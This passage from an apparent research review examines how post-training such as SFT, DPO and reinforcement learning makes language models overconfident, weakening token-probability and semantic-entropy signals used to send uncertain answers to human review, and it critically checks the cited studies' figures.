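| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

Confident errors rose from 97 in the base model to 1,366 in the instruct model for Mistral-7B, and from 38 to 596 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Across the five pairs, the instruct models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. Part of the increase comes from the instruct models passing two to four times as many answers, but the share of passed answers that were wrong also rose by a factor of three to ten.

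If a review costs 4 units and an error costs 100, as in the earlier example, releasing a group of answers without review saves money only when fewer than 4 percent are wrong. All five base models meet that condition, though Mistral-7B barely does. Compared with reviewing everything, releasing answers from Mistral-7B's base model saves 200 units over the whole question set, while releasing them from its instruct model loses about 115,000.

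Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were factually false. In one, Qwen3-8B answered with a confidence of 0.987 that the capital of Saskatchewan is Saskatoon, when it is Regina. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

### A shifted scale or a worse ranking

These figures could come from a change of scale alone, as with the shifted scores in the earlier example, so they don't by themselves show that the instruct models rank their answers worse. For Mistral-7B, 20 percent of the base model's right answers and 0.9 percent of its wrong ones passed the threshold, compared with 45 percent and 10.5 percent for the instruct model. A single ranking could produce both results at two different thresholds. In another part of the study, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raised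 an older Mistral base model's confident errors from 186 to 1,341 without any post-training.

Comparing the models' error rates at equal coverage would separate the two explanations. This would require raising the instruct model's threshold until it passed only as many answers as the base model. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison. They give error rates at several levels of coverage for two instruct models, but not for the base models.

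Their figures do allow a rough estimate for Mistral-7B. If errors don't become more common as confidence rises, at least about 15 percent of the instruct model's 2,475 most confident answers were wrong, compared with 3.9 percent for the base model at the same coverage. The instruct model passed 5,537 answers in that test, of which 25.4 percent were wrong. The error rate was 22.3 percent among the most confident 80 percent of them and 20.9 percent among the most confident 70 percent, or about 810 errors in 3,876 answers. The answers between those two cutoffs were therefore 32 percent wrong. The 1,401 answers ranked just above them would then contain at most about 450 of the 810 errors, which leaves at least 360 in the top 2,475.

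Some of this gap comes from the drop in accuracy, from 52.3 percent in the base model to 41.6 percent in the instruct model. But if the instruct model had passed the same shares of its right and wrong answers as the base model, the lower accuracy would have raised the error rate only to about 6 percent. Most of the rest probably comes from worse ranking among the most confident answers.

The same calculation is inconclusive for Qwen3-8B. Its error rate falls faster as the threshold rises, from 26.2 percent to 18.0 percent at the 70 percent mark. The published figures don't rule out that a much stricter threshold would match the base model.

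The study's accuracy figures conflict, which makes these findings less certain. In the main results, every instruct model is 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than its base model, but in a separate breakdown by question set, every instruct model listed is more accurate. Mistral-7B, for example, goes from 28.5 to 38.2 percent on PopQA and from 45.1 to 59.6 percent on TriviaQA. In the same breakdown, Mistral-7B's base model passes 5,935 answers, 63 of them wrong, and its instruct model passes 10,603, 1,630 of them wrong. Huang and colleagues don't explain the conflict. Both sets of results show a large rise in the share of passed answers that are wrong, but the size of the rise, and how much of it lower accuracy could explain, depend on which results are correct.

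*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) supports the general direction of these findings. It compared three base models with their instruct versions and found that instruction tuning consistently raised confidence and worsened calibration, with little change in accuracy.

### The chat template's share of the increase

An instruct model normally receives a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates significantly reduce the variety of a model's outputs, so the template alone could raise confidence. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave three instruct models the question without the template. The table shows the number of confident errors under each condition.

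| Model | Base | Instruct with template | Instruct with bare question | Share of added errors that remain without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Even without the template, the instruct models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that weight changes explain most of the increase, but their counts barely support this for Mistral-7B and contradict it for the other two models. For LLaMA-3-8B, removing the template eliminated 85 percent of the added errors.

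The prompts also differed in more than the template. The base model's prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to answer with only a name. The bare prompt had neither, although Huang and colleagues describe the two as identical. The counts also differ from the main results. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose by a factor of 10 in these counts and 35 in the main results.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a more controlled version of this test. They gave six base models and their instruct versions the same prompt for MMLU questions, then tested the instruct versions again with the chat template. Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose at both steps. The effect of tuning without the template varied widely, with ECE rising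 from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

This is good evidence that the weights matter more than the template when the answer is a single letter. It doesn't settle the question for free-text answers, where a template can also change how the model begins its reply and how much it writes.

### Confident errors after SFT, DPO and RLVR

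The released instruct models went through several kinds of post-training, and comparing only the first and last versions cannot separate their effects. Tülu 3, an open post-training project based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, published the model after each stage. Huang and colleagues tested each version on all 22,267 questions. First-token entropy, in the last column, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

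| Stage | Coverage at 0.95 | Selective risk | Confident errors | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 4.1% | 63 | 3.63 |
| SFT | 14.4% | 8.0% | 258 | 2.82 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% | 621 | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 13.5% | 852 | 1.94 |

Coverage and selective risk rose at every stage. SFT quadrupled confident errors, DPO added the largest number, and RLVR, which rewards a model for committing to its best guess, added 231 more. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so their length doesn't explain the trend. These figures also come from a fixed threshold, and coverage more than quadrupled between the first stage and the last, so they show a steady rise in confidence but not how much the ranking deteriorated at each stage.

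The change in training data is a more likely reason for the jump after SFT than the loss alone. Huang and colleagues attribute the jump to the next-token loss, which penalises spread-out probabilities when each example has one correct next token. But pre-training uses the same loss, and its examples also have one correct next token, so the loss alone cannot explain the jump. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models during SFT and found that SFT raised average log-probabilities for most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved.

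A second series of models, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, shows that the score can fall just because answers are wordier. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT came from the model answering in sentences of about 10 tokens instead of names of about 3. Many ordinary words in a sentence have likely alternatives, so their probabilities are often only 0.70 to 0.85, which lowers the average. The model had not become more cautious, since its first-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98. Coverage at 0.95 fell from 13.8 percent to 0.4 percent. An operator who moved to a wordier model with the same threshold could therefore send nearly everything to review, even if its answers were just as accurate.

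### Sampling the confident errors again

Huang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among samples could expose the confident errors. They took 1,000 of these errors from the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled 10 new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral-7B repeated its wrong answer 68.4 percent of the time, and Qwen3-8B 72.3 percent. The correct answer appeared in only 7.1 and 5.9 percent of cases, respectively. At a temperature of 1.0, the models still repeated the error 44 and 50 percent of the time.

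Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the instruct models. The signal is almost completely lost because the instruct models' samples nearly always agree, whether the answer is right or wrong. But Huang and colleagues don't break down these figures by model or question set, or specify whether the instruct figure covers all answers or only the confident ones. The second omission matters because ranking answers that all scored above 0.95 is much harder than ranking all answers.

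On that harder task, self-consistency over 10 samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for the instruct version of Mistral-7B and 0.516 for that of Qwen3-8B. The original token-probability score reached 0.661 and 0.723, and the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Among confident answers, the signals that needed the least compute were also the most informative, although none brought error rates close to those of the base models at a useful coverage.

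### Where in the network the confidence appears

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces token probabilities. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Huang and colleagues used it to follow the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, through the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The margin stayed below about 0.3 until layer 26, then grew past 4 within about three layers. A margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the next most probable token.

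Huang and colleagues examined only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95, and conclude that overconfidence emerges in the late layers. But confident right answers had the same late surge in confidence as confident errors, in both the base model and the instruct model. The experiment therefore shows where confident answers form, whether right or wrong, and gives much weaker evidence about where post-training damaged the confidence signal.

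Earlier layers still carry some information about which answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong confident answers. At layer 24, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.781 before DPO training and 0.786 after ten passes of it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B was very similar before and after post-training. They also found that "entropy neurons", which adjust how spread out the output probabilities are, had barely changed, so these neurons don't explain the change in confidence.

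Larger instruct models may give their wrong answers more probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model gave the first tokens of the correct answer at least 20 percent probability but chose a different token. In instruct models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama family. In base models, it stayed near 0.30.

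Yeom and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the correct option as the score. The instruct models had AUROCs of 0.974 to 0.999, compared with 0.558 to 0.748 for the base models. But an operator deciding whether to defer can't use this score, because they don't know which option is correct.

### Defenses at answer time

Huang and colleagues tested five defenses against confident errors that require no retraining: a prompt that tells the model to admit uncertainty, a request to check its own answer, agreement among samples, a decoding method that contrasts early and late layers, and a threshold on entropy. The test used equal numbers of confident errors and confident right answers. They report that the defenses removed at most 5 to 8 percent of the errors when required to keep at least 97 percent of the right answers.

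That rule suits a chatbot that can't pass questions to a reviewer. In a deferral system, sending a right answer to review does little harm. The prompt that told Qwen3-8B to write "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 449 confident errors, about 75 percent of the total. It also lost 209 right answers and failed the test because it kept only 65 percent of them. At the earlier prices, each error sent to review saves 96 units and each right answer costs 4. If all the affected answers went to review, the prompt would save about 43,000 units and cost about 840. Huang and colleagues understate this result in their summary, where they list the 65 percent retention next to an error reduction of only 5.6 percent.

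Results for the same prompt varied widely. The prompt removed 7.8 percent of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 5.0 percent of LLaMA-3.1-8B's. An entropy threshold without the 97 percent rule was more consistent, removing 28 to 65 percent of errors across four models while keeping 54 to 89 percent of right answers. Asking the Tülu 3 DPO model to check its own answers removed 99.5 percent of the errors but kept only 1.9 percent of the right answers, so nearly every answer would go to review.

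Sending a flagged question back to the same model with more information is less reliable than sending it to a person. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the correct evidence for questions it had confidently answered wrong, it still got 32 percent of them wrong.

### A limit on DPO's margin

Huang and colleagues also changed the training itself. Let Δ be the quantity that DPO tries to raise, the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

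−β × σ(−βΔ),

which is negative for every finite Δ. However far apart the two answers already are, separating them further still lowers the loss a little. They argue that on facts the model doesn't know, this pressure produces confidence without knowledge.

The proof holds for a single pair of answers with one fixed label. If 30 percent of raters preferred the other answer, the loss would be lowest at βΔ = 0.85, and training would not push the margin beyond that point. Preference datasets usually give only one label per pair, so the problem does arise in practice, but the slope of the loss shrinks quickly as the margin grows. At βΔ = 5, it is less than 1 percent of β. The proof shows that the loss sets no limit on the margin, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes the margin very large.

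Their method, BDM-DPO, replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a cap:

cap = M₀ × exp(−γ × H / log V).

H is the starting model's first-token entropy on the question, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1 in the main experiments. Once a preference pair reaches the cap, it stops affecting the weights. The cap is slightly lower where the starting model was less certain. For Mistral-7B, it is about 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9 and about 2.8 at an entropy of 3. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO led to 153 confident errors, a fixed cap to 142, and the best entropy-dependent cap to 138, so most of the benefit came from having a cap at all rather than from varying it with entropy.

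The largest reduction, 35.3 percent, came after eight passes over 3,000 preference pairs, when Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the cap. The model had made 1,615 before DPO, so nearly all of the reduction came from preventing errors that ordinary DPO added. Accuracy was also higher with the cap, at 47.6 percent compared with 43.8 percent for ordinary DPO. After a single pass, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4 percent, from 1,630 with ordinary DPO to 1,591, and the share of passed answers that were wrong fell from 15.4 to 15.0 percent.

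*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead modifies DPO to swap the preferred and rejected answers when the labels conflict with the facts. A cap limits how strongly the model learns from a bad label, but the model still learns the wrong preference.

For deferral, the cap's effect on ranking matters more than its effect on the number of errors. Among answers above 0.95, the cap raised the AUROC of the token-probability score from 0.564 under ordinary DPO to 0.714, and that of self-consistency from 0.508 to 0.658. Huang and colleagues don't say how many training passes produced these figures. If the improvement holds after a normal amount of training, an operator could gain much more by setting a new threshold than the 2.4 percent reduction suggests.

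## Repeated samples that no longer disagree

Agreement among samples is a useful confidence signal only if a model that doesn't know an answer gives different answers on different tries. Post-training can make such a model repeat the same answer instead. In the instruct models that Huang and colleagues tested, semantic entropy was little better than guessing because the samples nearly always agreed. Other studies find the same loss of variety, but its size depends on the model, the training data and the method for judging whether two answers mean the same thing.

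### From ten answers to one number

The standard procedure comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The system samples ten answers at a temperature of 1, then groups together answers that another language model judges to imply each other, given the question. Each group's share of the samples serves as its probability.

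Suppose the question is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six samples name KRAS G12C, which is right, three name KRAS G12D, and one names something else. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum, and a nine-to-one split would give 0.33. A pipeline that defers above 0.5 would defer the sotorasib question but release an answer when only one of the ten samples differed.

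If all ten samples fall into one group, the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the entropy is zero whether all ten name G12C or all ten name G12D. Unanimity is also imperfect evidence of certainty, because a model that gives an answer 74 percent of the time will still give it ten times in a row on about one question in 20.

Semantic entropy worked well on the chat models of 2023. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six of them, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using five question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning, and it did about as well on the largest models as on the smallest. Post-training therefore doesn't always destroy the signal. But the researchers designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and they caution that it doesn't help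 when a model is consistently wrong.

### Counting unanimous questions

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often all the samples fall into one group. The main comparisons used the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, with ten samples per question at temperature 1 and at most 40 tokens per answer. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits.

| Model | Average groups per question | Questions with a single group |
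|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruct | 7.27 | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Zephyr, after SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| Tülu 3, after DPO and RLVR | 9.31 | 0.5% |

Questions with a single group all tie at an entropy of zero, so the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

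Qwen3-14B's base and instruct versions differ greatly, but the base model's figures don't show a useful signal either. Its average semantic entropy was 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30, so nearly every question looked equally uncertain. Liu doesn't report how well this entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that post-training removed a useful signal, and not just variety among the samples, comes mainly from Huang and colleagues, who measured AUROC on both base and instruct models.

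### The grouping method changes the count

Liu's main method groups answers by spelling, merging two if they share at least 40 percent of all the pairs of adjacent characters found in either. On the full set of 790 TruthfulQA questions, it put all ten samples in one group for 40 percent of questions. A second method merges answers whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, are similar enough, and this raised the share to 79 percent. On the 200-question subset, checking for entailment, as Farquhar and colleagues do, put all ten samples in one group for only 6 to 9 percent of questions, compared with 28.5 percent for the spelling method.

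"The drug targets KRAS G12C" and "The drug targets KRAS G12D" share nearly all their character pairs, so the spelling method would merge a right answer with a wrong one. Comparing embeddings can cause the same error. The entailment method can instead separate two long answers that agree on the main point, because they may not imply each other if they add different details.

The similarity threshold matters as much as the method. In Liu's appendix, the share of questions with unanimous answers falls from 59 to 29 percent as the threshold for spelling similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.6. In the main text, the share rises with the threshold, which cannot be right, because a stricter threshold can only split groups of answers.

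Liu also ran two unrelated embedding models on the same 50 questions, using samples from Mistral-7B's instruct version. One put all of a question's samples in a single group for 78 percent of the questions, and the other did so for 92 percent, although the spelling method had done so for only 1 percent of the larger set with this model. The number of groups per question correlated at just 0.033 between the two embedding models. This result is better read as a warning than as the independent replication Liu takes it for, because an operator has to know which questions lack disagreement, and the two models barely agree on that.

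Unanimity cannot explain the entailment results, because at least 91 percent of questions had some disagreement under that method, yet semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51. One likely cause is that the entailment models split paraphrases into separate groups, so the entropy partly measured wording. Another is TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions, since a model can repeat a popular myth on one question and waver over a true answer on the next. Even among questions where the spelling method found several groups, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572.

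The 40-token limit also inflated the count of unanimous questions. Answers averaged 27 words under that limit and 115 words under a 200-token limit, so the main runs mostly compared the openings of longer answers. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut Qwen3-14B's share of unanimous questions from 32 to 8 percent, partly because longer texts have more room to differ in spelling. The base model's share stayed near zero at every length, so post-training did reduce variety. However, the 28.5 percent figure applies to short outputs grouped in one particular way.

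### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring disagreement back

An operator might try to restore disagreement by sampling more randomly. Liu tested this with five samples on each of 50 questions. At a temperature of 0.3, all five answers fell into a single group on 62 percent of the questions. That share was 42 percent at a temperature of 1 and 38 percent at 1.5, a difference of two questions. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, a common setting, made single groups slightly more frequent.

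Raising the temperature adds little variety if one continuation already holds nearly all the probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration with a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training typically reduced it two- to fivefold, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. These differences compound with length, so over ten tokens a branching factor of 2.4 leaves about 6,300 plausible sequences, while 1.2 leaves about six.

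The study included Llama-3-70B, which is far larger than any model in Liu's tests. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, moving from low-randomness to fully random sampling lowered the base model's accuracy from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, but the instruct model's only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent. This stability is welcome in a chatbot, but it also means that extra randomness reveals fewer of the alternatives a deferral system needs.

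Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that already existed in the base model. To test this, they let the 70-billion-parameter base model write and had a small instruct model supply single words wherever the base model's confidence was low. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped, so a few assistant-style words can narrow the rest of the answer. The instruct models also received their usual chat templates, so the two-to-fivefold reduction combines the effects of new weights and a new format.

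A low branching factor limits variety in both wording and meaning, but the two don't always change together. Proskurina and colleagues found that when instruction tuning made a model less uncertain about its answer, the wording of its explanations could become either more or less varied, depending on the model and the measure. Ten differently worded answers may therefore express fewer than ten distinct possibilities.

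### Training data and the stage where variety disappears

Liu attributes the loss of disagreement mostly to DPO rather than SFT, but the evidence is weak. In the Zephyr line, the number of unanimous questions out of 200 rose from 0 in the base model to 3 after SFT (1.5 percent) and 8 after DPO (4.0 percent). The average number of groups fell about as much after SFT (0.65) as after DPO (0.62). In the Tülu 3 line, the average rose again after DPO and RLVR, and only one question ended with a single group.

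Huang and colleagues also studied Tülu 3 and found more confident errors after every stage. The two results are compatible because they concern different outputs. Huang and colleagues scored the token probabilities of names about three tokens long, while Liu compared the wording of much longer answers. A model can assign a higher probability to a name and still word an explanation in many ways.

A larger comparison suggests that the loss of variety depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks with 16 samples per prompt. They measured variety as the average distance between the samples' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

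| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (trained to answer directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but lost variety at different stages. Think's SFT examples came from two teacher models, which probably explains its large early drop in variety. Instruct's SFT examples came from more varied sources. Its SFT started from the Think model and restored some of the lost variety, leaving more for DPO to remove. Yang and colleagues saw a similar inconsistency in OLMo-2, where SFT reduced variety more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model but less in the 13-billion-parameter model. An operator therefore can't tell from the name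 of a training method whether a model's samples will still disagree.

In Olmo 3, the effective number of distinct outputs among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of wording held steady or rose. This supports Liu's view that comparing the wording of samples can miss repeated content. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore the lost variety, so the loss was in the weights.

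Samples can also agree more often because the model has learned to solve the problem, in which case agreement is the correct signal. On GSM8K, the share of single attempts that were right rose from 56 percent in the base model to 93 percent in the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect by measuring variety among correct outputs alone. By that measure, 83 percent of the loss in variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38 percent remained on a set of programming problems. For deferral, though, variety among correct outputs hardly matters, because the operator needs to know whether the remaining wrong answers still vary.

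### Token entropy as a fallback

When the samples agree, the probabilities inside a single answer may still contain information. Liu tested token entropy, the model's average uncertainty over the next token, computed from one answer. It fell by about a third across the Zephyr line, from 1.18 to 0.78. On the TruthfulQA questions where all the samples fell into one group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy, and required about a tenth as much generation.

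That signal is weak and uncertain. The grader was a 3-billion-parameter model that agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers on 77 percent of the cases where the two could be compared. In other runs in Liu's study, some with different models or grading, token entropy's overall AUROC on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.49 to 0.62.

Token entropy did better on mathematics. The highest token entropy in the answer had an AUROC of 0.724 on 500 GSM8K problems. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4 percent of all the problems and 93.2 percent of the half it was most confident about. Its accuracy on the most confident 30 percent was 92.0 percent, so a stricter threshold brought no further gain. At the earlier prices of 4 units for a review and 100 for an error, releasing the answers in that 30 percent would cost an average of 8 units each, twice as much as reviewing them.

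An answer's length predicted errors better than its entropy did. Long answers were more often wrong, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.849. Keeping the shorter half of the answers gave 96.0 percent accuracy, just enough to break even at those prices. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. Liu argues that entropy is still the more general signal because length doesn't predict errors on factual questions. But on 300 factual questions from two sets, adding entropy to length gave no statistically significant improvement either.

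### Errors that larger models repeat

No study described here repeats Liu's count on a base and instruct pair larger than 14 billion parameters, though several examine sampled answers from larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues tested agreement as a confidence score on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found many instruct models overconfident. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that instruct models told less varied stories than their base versions, and that stories from larger instruct models were generally the least varied. Stories have no right answer, so this result shows that variety also narrows in larger models, but not how that affects errors.

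In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama instruct models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all matched the model's wrong main answer in meaning. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

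The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from right answers, as ranges over four models and both question sets.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail in the last column, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the repeated samples agreed. The other two signals also perform worse there, which is more informative because it shows that a model that repeats an error also tends to give it a high probability and to endorse it when asked.

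These figures help explain why results were good in 2023 and poor later. AUROC over all errors is the average of the two columns, weighted by how common each kind of error is. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. With the same method, the overall AUROC would be 0.84 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.60 if four-fifths were. Tan and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show how much of the repetition came from post-training.

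### An escalation rule that stays silent

A rule that escalates when sampled answers disagree never catches an error that the model repeats in every sample. The operator can't fix this by making the rule stricter, because these questions all have an entropy of zero and the rule can't separate them. If 40 percent of questions have zero entropy, the strictest threshold that lets any answer through without escalation lets through all 40 percent.

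Liu's figures can be used to estimate the cost of those tied answers. About 316 of the 790 TruthfulQA questions had a single group under the spelling method. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.548 overall and 0.572 on the other questions, which implies that about 57 percent of the unanimous answers were right, compared with 55 percent of all answers. Releasing the unanimous answers would let through about 135 errors, at a cost of 13,500 units, while reviewing all 316 would cost 1,264. TruthfulQA is designed to provoke errors, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer, but on these questions unanimity would have barely helped this operator distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

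Reviewers also can't detect the problem from their workload, because fewer cases reach them when samples agree more often, whether the model has become more accurate or only more repetitive. Comparing the share of unanimous questions before and after a model change requires no labelled data, and Liu suggests distrusting sample-based signals when that share exceeds 5 percent. This cut-off can't be universal because the share depends so much on how the samples are grouped. With a fixed grouping method, a sudden rise is still a good reason to have people check some of the unanimous answers.

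Catching these errors requires information from outside the model's own samples. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests checking persistent errors against external sources. Another model can also help, because different models tend to make different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But an escalation rule based on agreement among Qwen's samples would never send Qwen's self-consistent errors to Llama.

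## Overconfidence from reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence during training. The average rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03). A threshold of 0.95 was therefore about one standard deviation above the average before training and about one below it after. An operator who kept that threshold would probably go from deferring most answers to releasing most of them.

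The published formula for the score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A 1,000-token solution would then need an average token probability of 0.99998 to score 0.98, so the reported scores are more likely per-token averages.

Training also made the model more accurate, which can lower ECE even while the model grows more confident in its wrong answers. Ma and colleagues therefore added a second measure, positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five sets of competition math problems, though their text gives these figures as the result for AIME 2024. The table shows each set before and after GRPO.

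| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.078 → 0.104 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.483 → 0.556 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.255 → 0.277 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.315 → 0.370 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
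| Average | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.776 → 0.749 |

ECE fell on every set and PCE rose on every set, so an operator who tracked only ECE would have recorded an improvement. (Ma and colleagues print an average ECE of 0.248 after training and an average AUROC of 0.796 before it, which don't match their own figures for the five sets.)

The sizes of these changes are uncertain. By the published formula, PCE can't exceed ECE, yet it does in most of the table, perhaps because the calculation divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total. ECE also can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On AIME 2024, average confidence is 0.98 and accuracy is 42.5 percent, so ECE must be at least 0.55, but the value in the table is 0.370. The confidence averages and the calibration errors therefore can't describe the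 same scores on the same answers, although both suggest a more confident model.

### What the correctness reward leaves open

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that this overconfidence is built into the reward. Take one question, and let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the solution path y, meaning the whole text from the first token to the final answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

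J = Σ p(y), summed over the correct paths.

J is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a distribution that gives a single path all the probability. If that path is correct, J is 1, the highest possible value. Ma and colleagues conclude that every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct path.

That conclusion is too strong. If a question has three correct paths, a model that gives each a probability of one-third also earns an expected reward of 1. The detailed proof in their appendix shows that every distribution confined to correct paths is optimal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same result but draws the opposite conclusion, that the reward does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct solutions.

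The proof also assumes that the question has a correct path, that the model can shift its probability freely, and that the training objective neither rewards variety nor penalises distance from the starting model. Ma and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their run. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that adding the penalty leaves a single optimum. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers. If the starting model gave its only two correct paths probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, these would approach 0.75 and 0.25.

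Even if a model did put all its probability on one correct path, it would not be overconfident on that question, because it would always be right. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence arises on other questions because a model's probabilities change smoothly from one question to a similar one, while the right answer can change abruptly. If one number in a problem changes, the model may remain just as certain of an answer that is now wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

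The earlier example with two possible answers gives a more direct argument. As far as the model can tell, the first answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and the second has a 40 percent chance. Always giving the first answer earns the most reward, so the optimal model is completely confident and wrong 40 percent of the time. Overconfidence is the only optimum here, unlike in the proof for a single question.

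### How training picks a winner

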